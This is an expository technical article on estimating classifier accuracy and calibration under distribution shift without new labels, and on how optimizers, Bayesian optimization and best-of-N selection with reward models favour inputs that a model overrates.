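A hospital can collect thousands of scans from a new machine within weeks but may wait months for confirmed diagnoses. Until then, it has labelled scans from the old machine, unlabelled scans from the new one, and the model's predictions on both. Several methods use these to estimate accuracy or calibration on the new inputs. Each method assumes something about how the data changed, and unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to verify that assumption.

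### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without some assumption about the shift or the classifier. Knowing the exact old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs is not enough, so collecting more labeled data from the old distribution or unlabeled data from the new one does not help. An assumption about the shift lets us determine the accuracy of every classifier only if it leaves one possible relation between inputs and labels in the new data, because if two remain, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other.

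The same argument applies to calibration. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, and the only input is a feature that equals 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. A model that assigns "positive" a probability of 0.8 when the feature is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0 is perfectly calibrated. In new data, the feature equals 1 in 74% of cases instead of 50%.

Under covariate shift, the relation between feature and label has not changed, so the model is still perfectly calibrated. Under label shift, positives have become more common, but the feature still equals 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. If π is the new share of positives, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.74, so π = 0.9.

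| | Feature is 1 | Feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new inputs | 74% | 26% |
| Stated probability of "positive" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| True share of positives under covariate shift | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| True share of positives under label shift | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The calibration error of the positive-class probability is 0 under covariate shift and 0.74 × 0.17 + 0.26 × 0.49, or about 0.26, under label shift. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. If the tester makes no assumption, the error could be anything from 0 to 0.80.

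Knowing the model's accuracy would not be enough to tell which assumption holds, because it is 80% under both. The model always gives its top answer a confidence of 0.8, so its top-answer calibration error is also 0 under both. Under label shift, however, its "positive" answers are right 97% of the time and its "negative" answers only 31% of the time. For other classifiers, accuracy also depends on the assumption. One that always answers "positive" would be right 64% of the time under covariate shift and 90% under label shift.

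Concept shift can be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random errors corrupt the labels. Measured accuracy then falls, but every statistic computed from inputs and predictions stays the same.

### Reweighting old labels under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, weighting old labelled cases by their density ratios gives an estimate of calibration error on the new inputs. The tester does the following:

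1. Estimate the density ratio for each old labelled input.
2. Sort the old predictions into bins by confidence, as for ECE.
3. In each bin, compute the average confidence and the share of right answers, counting each case in proportion to its ratio.
4. Average the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its total weight.

In the binary example, the ratios are 0.74/0.5 = 1.48 for inputs with feature 1 and 0.26/0.5 = 0.52 for the others. With more complex inputs, testers often estimate the ratios by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This classifier must also be well calibrated, which the tester can check because the source of every input is known.

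One simple method weights old cases only by how common their confidence is in the new data. It assumes that answers with a given confidence are right as often as before, which is what a calibration test is supposed to check. When Garg and colleagues used this method to estimate accuracy, it was off by 6.5 percentage points on average for natural changes to ImageNet, and by 27 points when a test of animal classes contained subgroups missing from the training data.

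Even with exact density ratios, weighting becomes less useful as the shift grows, because a few old cases carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted labels that would give about the same precision. The usual formula, due to Kish, is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the corresponding population value as the number of labels divided by the average squared weight. For a normally distributed input whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, the average squared weight is e^(μ²). With 10,000 old labels, this gives the following values.

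| Shift of the mean | Old labels expected beyond the new mean | Average squared weight | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1,587 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 standard deviations | 228 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 standard deviations | 13 | 8,100 | 1 |

After a shift of 3 standard deviations, half of the new inputs lie beyond the new mean, but only about 13 of the old labeled inputs do, so those 13 have to represent half of the new distribution. Small shifts in many features have the same effect. If each of 36 independent features shifts by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight is again e⁹.

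A tester who applies Kish's formula to the actual sample can miss this failure. After a shift of 3 standard deviations, the largest contributions to the average squared weight come from inputs around 6 standard deviations from the old mean, which a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not contain, so a typical sample would give an effective size of about 40 instead of 1. The formula is also only a rough guide to precision. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts with the same effective sample size and finds that the variance of the resulting coverage differs by a factor of two. The variance is highest when the large weights fall on the cases with the largest errors, which is to be expected when the model handles the new inputs badly.

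The weights are undefined where the training distribution has no mass. Software will still return an estimate, because it rescales the weights to sum to 1 however small they were. That estimate describes the old inputs that differ least from the new ones. One warning sign is that a second classifier can tell old inputs from new ones almost perfectly.

Dong and colleagues tested recalibration methods on a shift of this size. They trained networks on two collections of handwritten digits and applied them to photographs of house numbers. For LeNet-5, a small network, ECE on the photographs was 0.619 before adjustment and 0.637 after an importance-weighting method. Their method, which makes the average estimated probability at each confidence level agree between old and new inputs, reduced ECE to 0.215. Calibrating instead with labels from the photographs brought ECE down to 0.010. The importance-weighting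 method did somewhat better on two larger networks, but ECE stayed above 0.59 on both.

### Estimating new class shares under label shift

Under label shift, the tester needs one weight per class instead of one per input. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses these weights to estimate calibration error. In the binary example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for positives and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for negatives. Positives with feature 1 made up 40% of the old data, so they should make up 1.8 × 40% = 72% of the new data. The model gives a probability of 0.8 to 74% of the new inputs, so the estimated share of positives among them is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97. The same steps give an estimated share of 0.69 among inputs with a stated probability of 0.2, and the estimated calibration error is 0.26.

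The calculation of π in the example used the model's confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the calculation works only if this matrix is invertible. If a model predicted "positive" equally often for positives and negatives, its predictions would give no information about the new class shares.

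They also analyse a maximum likelihood method, which finds the class shares that best fit the model's probabilities on the new inputs. Its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower in their experiments, but it needs a model calibrated on the old data. If the model in the example gave overconfident probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the method would estimate that 80%, instead of 90%, of the new cases are positive.

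Popordanoska and colleagues compared their estimates with calibration errors computed from the true labels. The table shows four of their tests, two on sentiment in Amazon reviews and two on animal species in wildlife photographs. The values are class-by-class L2 errors multiplied by 100.

| Data and model | Old data | New data, using labels | New data, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
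| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Wildlife, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Wildlife, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

The estimates reflected most of the increase for the reviews but overstated it for the wildlife photographs, by almost a factor of two for ViT-Large. In experiments on tumour images, the estimates were least accurate with the smallest samples, of 1,000 old and 1,000 new images. The weights also became unreliable when a class had fewer than about 20 old examples, and a class with no old examples has no weight.

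These tests check the calculation only when the label shift assumption holds, because the researchers created each shift by resampling the classes in existing data, which kept the inputs typical of each class the same. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that real data typically does not satisfy this assumption.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

Other methods skip the weights and predict accuracy directly from the model's behaviour on new inputs. Garg and colleagues' 2022 method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong on 10% of old inputs and 10% of them have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 0.62, the predicted error rate is 25%. ATC usually worked better with entropy instead of confidence.

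The table compares it with two simpler predictions of accuracy: the model's average confidence and the rate at which two separately trained networks agree. The values are average differences from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on old data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
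| CIFAR-10, distortions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three on all six shifts, but its errors were much larger when a known class contained new subgroups. Garg and colleagues also studied a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. In this model, ATC estimates accuracy exactly if only the strength of the misleading correlation changes, but overestimates it if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data.

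The average-confidence column also gives a lower bound on calibration error, because calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On the satellite images, calibration error therefore averaged at least 0.128. Replacing the true accuracy with ATC's prediction gives a similar bound without labels, though it can be off by as much as the prediction is. A model may still be miscalibrated even if its predicted accuracy matches its average confidence, as the binary example shows.

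### Disagreement between models

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that if an ensemble of networks is calibrated for every class, the average disagreement between two members equals their average error rate. Suppose that on each photograph in some set, 90% of the networks answer "cat" and 10% answer "fox". Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If 90% of the photographs are of cats and the rest are of foxes, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If only 60% are of cats, the error rate rises to 0.42, but the disagreement is still 0.18.

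Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. The theorem requires calibration on the new data, and checking that requires the labels the method was meant to replace. They also show that the expected disagreement rate equals the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. It therefore can't provide an independent check of those probabilities.

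Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet images of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration worsened as disagreement among the networks increased, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can therefore help find inputs to check, but it is poor evidence that the ensemble is calibrated.

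*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not require calibration. It plots many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. Agreement rates between pairs of networks lay close to nearly the same line, and a tester can fit this agreement line without new labels. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line predicts 81.0% accuracy for a network with 90% accuracy on the ordinary images. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 80.0%.

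Baek and colleagues' method also comes with a partial check, since a tester can see without labels whether the agreement rates form a line. On most of the shifts where they did, the method's average error was about 2 percentage points or less. The rates did not form a line on tissue images from other hospitals or on wildlife photographs, and the average errors there were 5.5 and 5.0 points. ATC's errors on the same two collections were about 12 points.

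The finding that agreement and accuracy share a line is empirical. It comes from neural networks on particular benchmarks, and the researchers did not find it for other kinds of model. Corrupted labels would lower accuracy without changing any agreement rate, so the check would still pass. Errors in these accuracy estimates carry over to methods that rely on them. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) uses no new labels to correct the confidence of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as its accuracy estimate.

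### Weighted conformal intervals

Conformal prediction can be adapted to covariate shift if the density ratios are known. For a 90% interval, the tester does the following:

1. Record the size of the model's error on each old labelled case.
2. Give each error a weight equal to the density ratio of its input.
3. Add one infinitely large error, weighted by the density ratio of the new input.
4. Find the smallest error size at which the weights of all errors up to that size reach 90% of the total.
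5. Add this value to the prediction and subtract it to get the interval.

The resulting intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not apply to each input separately, or to the particular set of old labels the tester has. The guarantee also assumes that the model did not choose the new inputs.

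The infinite error in step 3 accounts for missing data, but it makes the interval cover the whole number line whenever the new input's own weight exceeds 10% of the total. With 10,000 old labels and one normally distributed input variable, this happens for about 0.6% of new inputs after a shift of 2 standard deviations and about a fifth after a shift of 3. In a simulation by Pournaderi with 500 labels and a large shift, 37.8% of the intervals were infinite. Infinite intervals always contain the true value, so overall coverage in such a test could reach 90% even if the finite intervals covered only 84% of true values. A report on weighted intervals should therefore give the share that are infinite and the coverage of the rest.

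Pournaderi's remedy is to compute the weights from a compressed description of the input. If only one feature affects the outcome and the shift is in another, the tester can ignore the shifted feature and use all the old labels at full weight. In the simulation, compressing the input to a single number reduced the share of infinite intervals to 8.0%, and average coverage was 92.3%.

Compression can also turn a covariate shift into a change that no weighting can correct. In the earlier two-region model, a description that did not distinguish A from B would give every old case a weight of 1, even if all new inputs came from B. The tester would conclude that the model is right 80% of the time in B, when the true figure is 62%. Old data can suggest which features are safe to ignore, but only for the kinds of input it contains.

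In practice, testers have to estimate the weights. Pournaderi shows that under covariate shift, estimation error lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, when the weights are scaled to average 1. An average error of 0.1 could therefore lower the guarantee by 5 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, developed a similar method that weights classes and returns a set of possible labels for each input. Its guarantee is exact when the class weights are known, but holds only in the limit of large samples when they are estimated. On a wine quality dataset with altered class shares, sets based on estimated weights had slightly lower coverage than sets based on the true weights, but much better coverage than uncorrected sets.

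Another approach treats the model's own answers on new inputs as true labels. In an experiment from *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), the coverage of prediction sets built this way fell as the shift increased. An adjustment that enlarged the sets improved coverage, but the experiment assumed that the model's average loss on the new data was known, which would normally require labels.

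### Choosing an assumption

Knowing how the data arose is often the best guide to which kind of shift to assume. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a reasonable first assumption when a disease becomes more common. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a molecule's structure determines how strongly it binds. Several changes can also happen together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on estimating performance without labels makes strong assumptions about where the change originates, and studies cases where both the population and the data quality change at the same time.

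A tester who is unsure which assumption holds can compute the estimate under each plausible one and report all the estimates. In the binary example, these would be 0 and 0.26. They show how much the conclusion depends on the assumption, but they don't bound the true error, which could be as high as 0.80.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends a labelled sample from the new data when no structured shift can be justified. Even a small sample can help if the tester collects it where the assumptions give the most different predictions. In the example, these are the inputs with feature 0, of which 20% are positive under covariate shift and 69% under label shift. A tester could label ten of these inputs and conclude "label shift" if five or more are positive and "covariate shift" otherwise. This conclusion would be wrong about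 3% of the time under covariate shift and about 5% of the time under label shift. With more complex inputs, the tester needs a way to find the most informative cases. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) estimates the calibration error at each unlabelled input and requests labels where it is largest, although its estimates assume covariate shift.

The true share might also be neither 20% nor 69%. If 45 of 100 labelled inputs with feature 0 were positive, the tester would have to reject both assumptions and estimate the calibration gap for those inputs from the new labels. The estimate would be about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.05.

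## When an optimizer chooses the inputs

An optimizer searches for the inputs that a model rates highest, and an input can earn a high rating either because it is good or because the model overrates it. The search therefore favors inputs that the model overrates, whereas a hospital's new scanner changes images in ways that don't depend on the model's errors. As a result, a model can be well calibrated on random inputs and badly wrong about the one input that somebody acts on.

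### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose the true values of a set of candidates follow a standard normal distribution, and a model scores each candidate at its true value plus an independent standard normal error. If the model reports an interval of its score plus or minus 1.96, the intervals contain the true values of 95% of randomly chosen candidates. The table shows what happens to the top-scored candidate as the number of candidates grows.

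| Candidates searched | Average top score | Average true value of the winner | Coverage for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 15% |

True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of the winner's predicted score is error. The winner among 1,000 candidates is still 2.29 better on average than a random one, but the model predicts a gain of 4.58. Almost every interval that misses the true value is too high.

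The effect occurs even when there are few options to choose from. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options and a standard error of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average if all three are equally good. If neighbouring true values differ by 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixed.

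Companies have the same problem when they run many experiments and launch the changes that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this at Meta, where the experiments selected for launch often have inflated estimates and invalid confidence intervals. The problem is worst when the experiments have little statistical power.

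### Why an exact Bayesian escapes

Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with a prior, the distribution of true values the analyst expects before seeing the scores. In the example, an analyst who knows the distributions of true values and errors attributes half of any score to error. Given a score s, the true value follows a normal distribution with mean s/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% interval is s/2 ± 1.39. For a winner with a score of 4.58, the interval runs from 0.90 to 3.68.

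This interval has 95% coverage at every score, so it also has 95% coverage for the winner, whether the search compared ten candidates or a million. Knowing that the winner had the highest score adds no information about its true value beyond the score itself, which the analyst has already taken into account.

Shrinking the scores can also change which candidate wins, if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose candidate A scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and candidate B scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. With the same standard normal prior, the expected true values are 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6 for A and 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2 for B.

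The analyst does not always need to know the prior. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) explains a method of Efron's that estimates the correction from the scores alone. If the errors are normal with variance 1, the expected true value at score s is

s + (slope of the logarithm of the scores' density at s).

In the example, the scores are normal with variance 2, so the slope is −s/2 and the formula gives s/2. With real data, the slope is hardest to estimate at the top of the range, where there are few scores. The formula also still requires the right error distribution.

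### Faults that average tests miss

The model that reports its score plus or minus 1.96 is also Bayesian, but with a flat prior, under which all true values are equally plausible. Although this prior is wrong, the model passes several tests on random candidates. Its intervals have the correct coverage at every level, its PIT histogram is flat, and its stated variance equals its average squared error.

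Sorting the candidates by score exposes the fault, with coverage falling from 99% for scores near 0 to 74% near 3 and 48% near 4. Only about 2 in 1,000 random candidates score above 4, so a tester has to collect labels there deliberately. A proper scoring rule also helps if there is a better model to compare with. The average CRPS, where lower is better, is 0.56 for the flat prior and 0.40 for the correct one.

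*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) demonstrates the same failure in a simulation with 100,000 parameters. With a flat prior, 95% intervals covered 95.1% of all the parameters but only 65.4% of the 932 that the analysis selected as interesting. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) notes that the prior has a stronger influence under selection. Without selection, an analyst who knows little can choose a very wide prior and let the data dominate, but this choice fails under selection.

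A wrong error model can be even harder to detect. Suppose the analyst uses the right prior and reports s/2 ± 1.39, but one candidate in 1,000 has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Coverage over random candidates falls from 95% to about 94.9%, and detecting that drop would take labels for more than 300,000 random candidates. But in about 28% of searches over 1,000 candidates, one of these high-error candidates has the highest score, and coverage for the winner drops to about 69%. With 10,000 candidates, a high-error candidate wins about 95% of the time and coverage drops to about 5%. An analyst who knew about the rare errors would distrust any score above 6, because it is more likely to come from a high-error candidate than from an ordinary one.

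*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews problems in which an algorithm can learn a function accurately on average from a reasonable number of examples, yet cannot find a good optimum from those examples. One such problem is minimizing a certain class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. This is easy for an algorithm that can query the functions, but no algorithm working from a polynomial number of random samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum. The samples almost never reveal the details that determine where the minimum lies.

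Qian and colleagues also prove a positive result. For several standard problems and search algorithms, it is enough for the learned function to be accurate at the points the algorithm visits. A tester can therefore label inputs from the search path as well as the input the algorithm finally selects.

### Feedback covariate shift

The weighted conformal intervals in the previous section assume that the model did not choose the new inputs. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removes this assumption for what it calls feedback covariate shift. For example, an engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to design a new protein. The relation between a protein and its true properties stays fixed, as in ordinary covariate shift, but the distribution of designs depends on the training data.

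This dependence matters because the same chance errors in the training data affect both the model and the designs. If one protein's measurement happened to come out too high, the model will predict values that are too high for similar proteins, and the search will favour them.

The method considers each possible outcome for the designed protein in turn and asks whether it would be unusually surprising. For a 90% confidence set, the steps are as follows:

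1. Choose a grid of possible values for the design's true outcome, and start with one of them, y.
2. For each training example, retrain the model without that example but with the design included, as if its measured outcome were y. Record the retrained model's error on the example it did not see.
3. Work out which distribution of designs the retrained model would have produced. Weight the error by the density of the omitted example in that distribution, divided by its density in the training distribution.
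4. For the design itself, use the model trained on all the original data. Its error is the distance between y and the prediction, and its weight is the density ratio under the actual design distribution.
5. Scale the weights to add up to 1, and find the smallest error size at which the weights of all errors up to that size reach 90%.
6. Keep y if the design's error is no larger than this, and repeat for the next value on the grid.

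The confidence set consists of the values of y that are kept. Step 3 uses a different distribution of new inputs for each omitted example and each y, whereas ordinary weighting uses one fixed distribution. Fannjiang and colleagues proved that, apart from error due to the coarseness of the grid, the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time for any type of model and any amount of training data. As with ordinary weighting, the 90% is an average, in this case over repeated rounds of collecting data, training and designing.

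The proof assumes that the training distribution could have produced any input the engineer might design, and that the density ratios are known. In protein design, the second condition is often realistic. Engineers commonly create training proteins by making random substitutions with known probabilities, and they choose the design procedure themselves. If the procedure has no explicit formula, they can run it many times to estimate its distribution. Someone who inherits a dataset of unknown origin lacks these advantages.

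The guarantee is least useful for a search that always returns the highest-scored input. A training example then has a weight of zero unless the search would have returned it. Usually the design has all the weight, so the set contains every value on the grid. Similarly, an engineer who samples 1,000 designs and builds only the best-scored one must use density ratios based on the distribution of that final choice, not the distribution of the original 1,000.

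The calculation can also require training many models, for example more than 10,000 with 96 training proteins and 111 possible values of y. Ridge regression (a linear method) and Gaussian processes need only 97, because their predictions change linearly with y. With plentiful data, the engineer can instead train the model on one part of the data and use the other only for the intervals. Ordinary weighting is then valid again, because the model is fixed before the second part is used.

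#### Coverage for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins for which every possible design already had a measured brightness. Two parent proteins differ at 13 positions, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they trained a ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random proteins and drew one design, with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A λ of 0 means random choice, and larger values favour designs with higher predicted brightness.

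For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ increased. With 96 training proteins and λ of 4 or more, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the data, so they were valid but gave the engineer almost no information.

The intervals also showed how far to raise λ. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the lower end of a design's interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the parents. Ordinary covariate shift weighting, which has no coverage guarantee here, tended to give wider intervals than necessary, especially with little training data and large λ.

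A second experiment used about 8.5 million measured variants of a virus shell protein, with 10,000 held-out labels for the intervals. Coverage was again very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the sets were infinite. An infinite set always contains the true value, so if overall coverage was 90%, the finite sets covered at most about 88% of the true values. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5, values at which designs were better than the training proteins and few sets were infinite.

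### Calibration during Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization fits a model to the measurements of the true objective so far, uses the model's predictions and uncertainties to choose the next point, measures the objective there and refits the model. Many researchers have assumed that it needs well-calibrated uncertainty to work.

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, using four types of model on standard test functions, with 1,000 runs for each type. Each run started from 10 random points and added 90 chosen by the search. To measure calibration error, they compared the stated share of values below each quantile with the share observed on 1,000 random test points, then averaged the squared gaps. Regret is how far the best point found falls short of the true optimum.

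| Model | Regret | Calibration error after 100 random points | Calibration error after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.0022 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Random forest | 0.0316 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.5614 | 0.089 | 0.119 |

All four models were worse calibrated when trained on points from a search than when trained on the same number of random points. For the Gaussian process, the error was almost six times as large. Data from an optimizer is concentrated in the regions it searched, so it is a poor basis for claims about the rest of the space.

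Across all runs, better calibration correlated with lower regret (0.28), but mostly because of differences between model types. The correlation was close to zero among runs with a Gaussian process, an ensemble or a random forest, and negative for the Bayesian neural network. A model type can be better at both calibration and optimization without one causing the other.

Foldager and colleagues then recalibrated the models during the search. This lowered the calibration error for every type of model but did not generally reduce regret. In a second task, tuning the settings of a network that classifies handwritten digits, recalibration raised the Gaussian process's calibration error from 0.019 to 0.041.

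They also multiplied the stated uncertainties by constants between 0.01 and 100. Small changes hardly affected the search, but regret rose quickly once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08. At the same calibration error, overconfident models found better points than underconfident ones, probably because a search guided by very uncertain predictions resembles random search.

Small samples may explain why recalibration failed. For a perfectly calibrated model, the observed share of values below a quantile at level p has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of points. With 10 points, such a model has an expected calibration error of about 0.016, almost the same as the Gaussian process's error after a search. An adjustment fitted to so few points may correct for chance errors and make the model worse.

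These results do not show that calibration is unimportant when an optimizer chooses the inputs. Foldager and colleagues measured calibration at random points, not at the points the search chose, and they themselves question whether that is the right diagnosis. Bayesian optimization also takes a true measurement after every choice, so an overrated point wastes one trial. A search that relies on a fixed model has no such correction.

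### Best-of-N selection as a test of the highest ranks

Best-of-N selection is a simple search of this second kind. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses when drawing more answers makes the result worse.

Let u be the share of possible answers to a question that score below a given answer, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. All N answers fall below rank u with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density N u^(N−1). The expected quality of the winner is therefore

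V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, this average depends on a smaller and smaller part of the curve. At N = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1%.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers so that those in the lower half are right 40% of the time and those in the upper half 70%, except for the top 1%, which are right only 20% of the time. The table compares this reward model with one without this fault in the top 1%.

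| Answers drawn (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is right, with the fault | 54.5% | 66.2% | 62.6% | 46.3% | 23.8% |
| Winner is right, without the fault | 55.0% | 68.1% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The fault changes the accuracy of a random answer by only half a percentage point, but at N = 256 it cuts the winning answer's accuracy by about two thirds.

The formula uses the scores only to rank the answers. Recalibrating a reward model with any increasing function does not change which answer wins, so it cannot prevent this failure. A penalty for uncertainty can help, because it may lower one answer's score more than another's and change the ranking.

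Gui and colleagues also proved that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If quality never falls as the score rises, drawing more answers never lowers V(N). If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has at most one peak, and the right policy is to stop at the first N where one more answer brings no improvement. The change in V from N to N + 1 answers depends mainly on the slope of Q near rank N/(N + 1), which is 0.9 for N = 9 and 0.99 for N = 99.

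### How the errors behave at extreme scores

Whether Q falls at the top depends on the reward model's largest errors. Gui and colleagues consider a score equal to the true quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper limit. If answers are right half the time, with a quality of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a score of 10 means either a right answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. Under a standard normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right. The ratio is only 2.7 under a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, and 1.5 under a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

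| Error distribution | Right at score 3 | Right at score 10 | Right at score 100 | Effect of a very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | Approaches the best quality |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% | Returns to a random answer |

In the heavy-tailed case, there is a best number of answers. For this yes-or-no example it is 11, and with 5 degrees of freedom it is between 22 and 24. The size of the errors affects the height of the peak but has little effect on where it lies.

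Even normally distributed errors can make a large search harmful if they are larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer with a score of 2 is then right 67% of the time, but one with a score of 5 is right only 1.5% of the time, because the larger errors of wrong answers produce such high scores much more often. With enough candidates, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be wrong than one picked at random.

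Simulations with up to 512 candidates matched the theory. Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom caused quality to peak and then decline at every tested correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later loss by about 40%, so a better reward model delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. In one simulation where bad candidates had the larger errors, selection eventually made results worse, even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

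### Sixty-five reward-model tests

For real data, Gui and colleagues used a public benchmark from 2024 with 32 answers to each question, written by four language models. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of five tasks, for 65 pairs. Their tail statistic is the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers minus the average accuracy of all 32. A negative value means the four highest-scored answers are less accurate on average than answers chosen at random.

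Six of the 65 pairs had negative values, all in code generation. The table gives each reward model's rank accuracy, which measures how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail statistic | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
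| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |

The wrong programs at the top of these rankings looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax and documentation.

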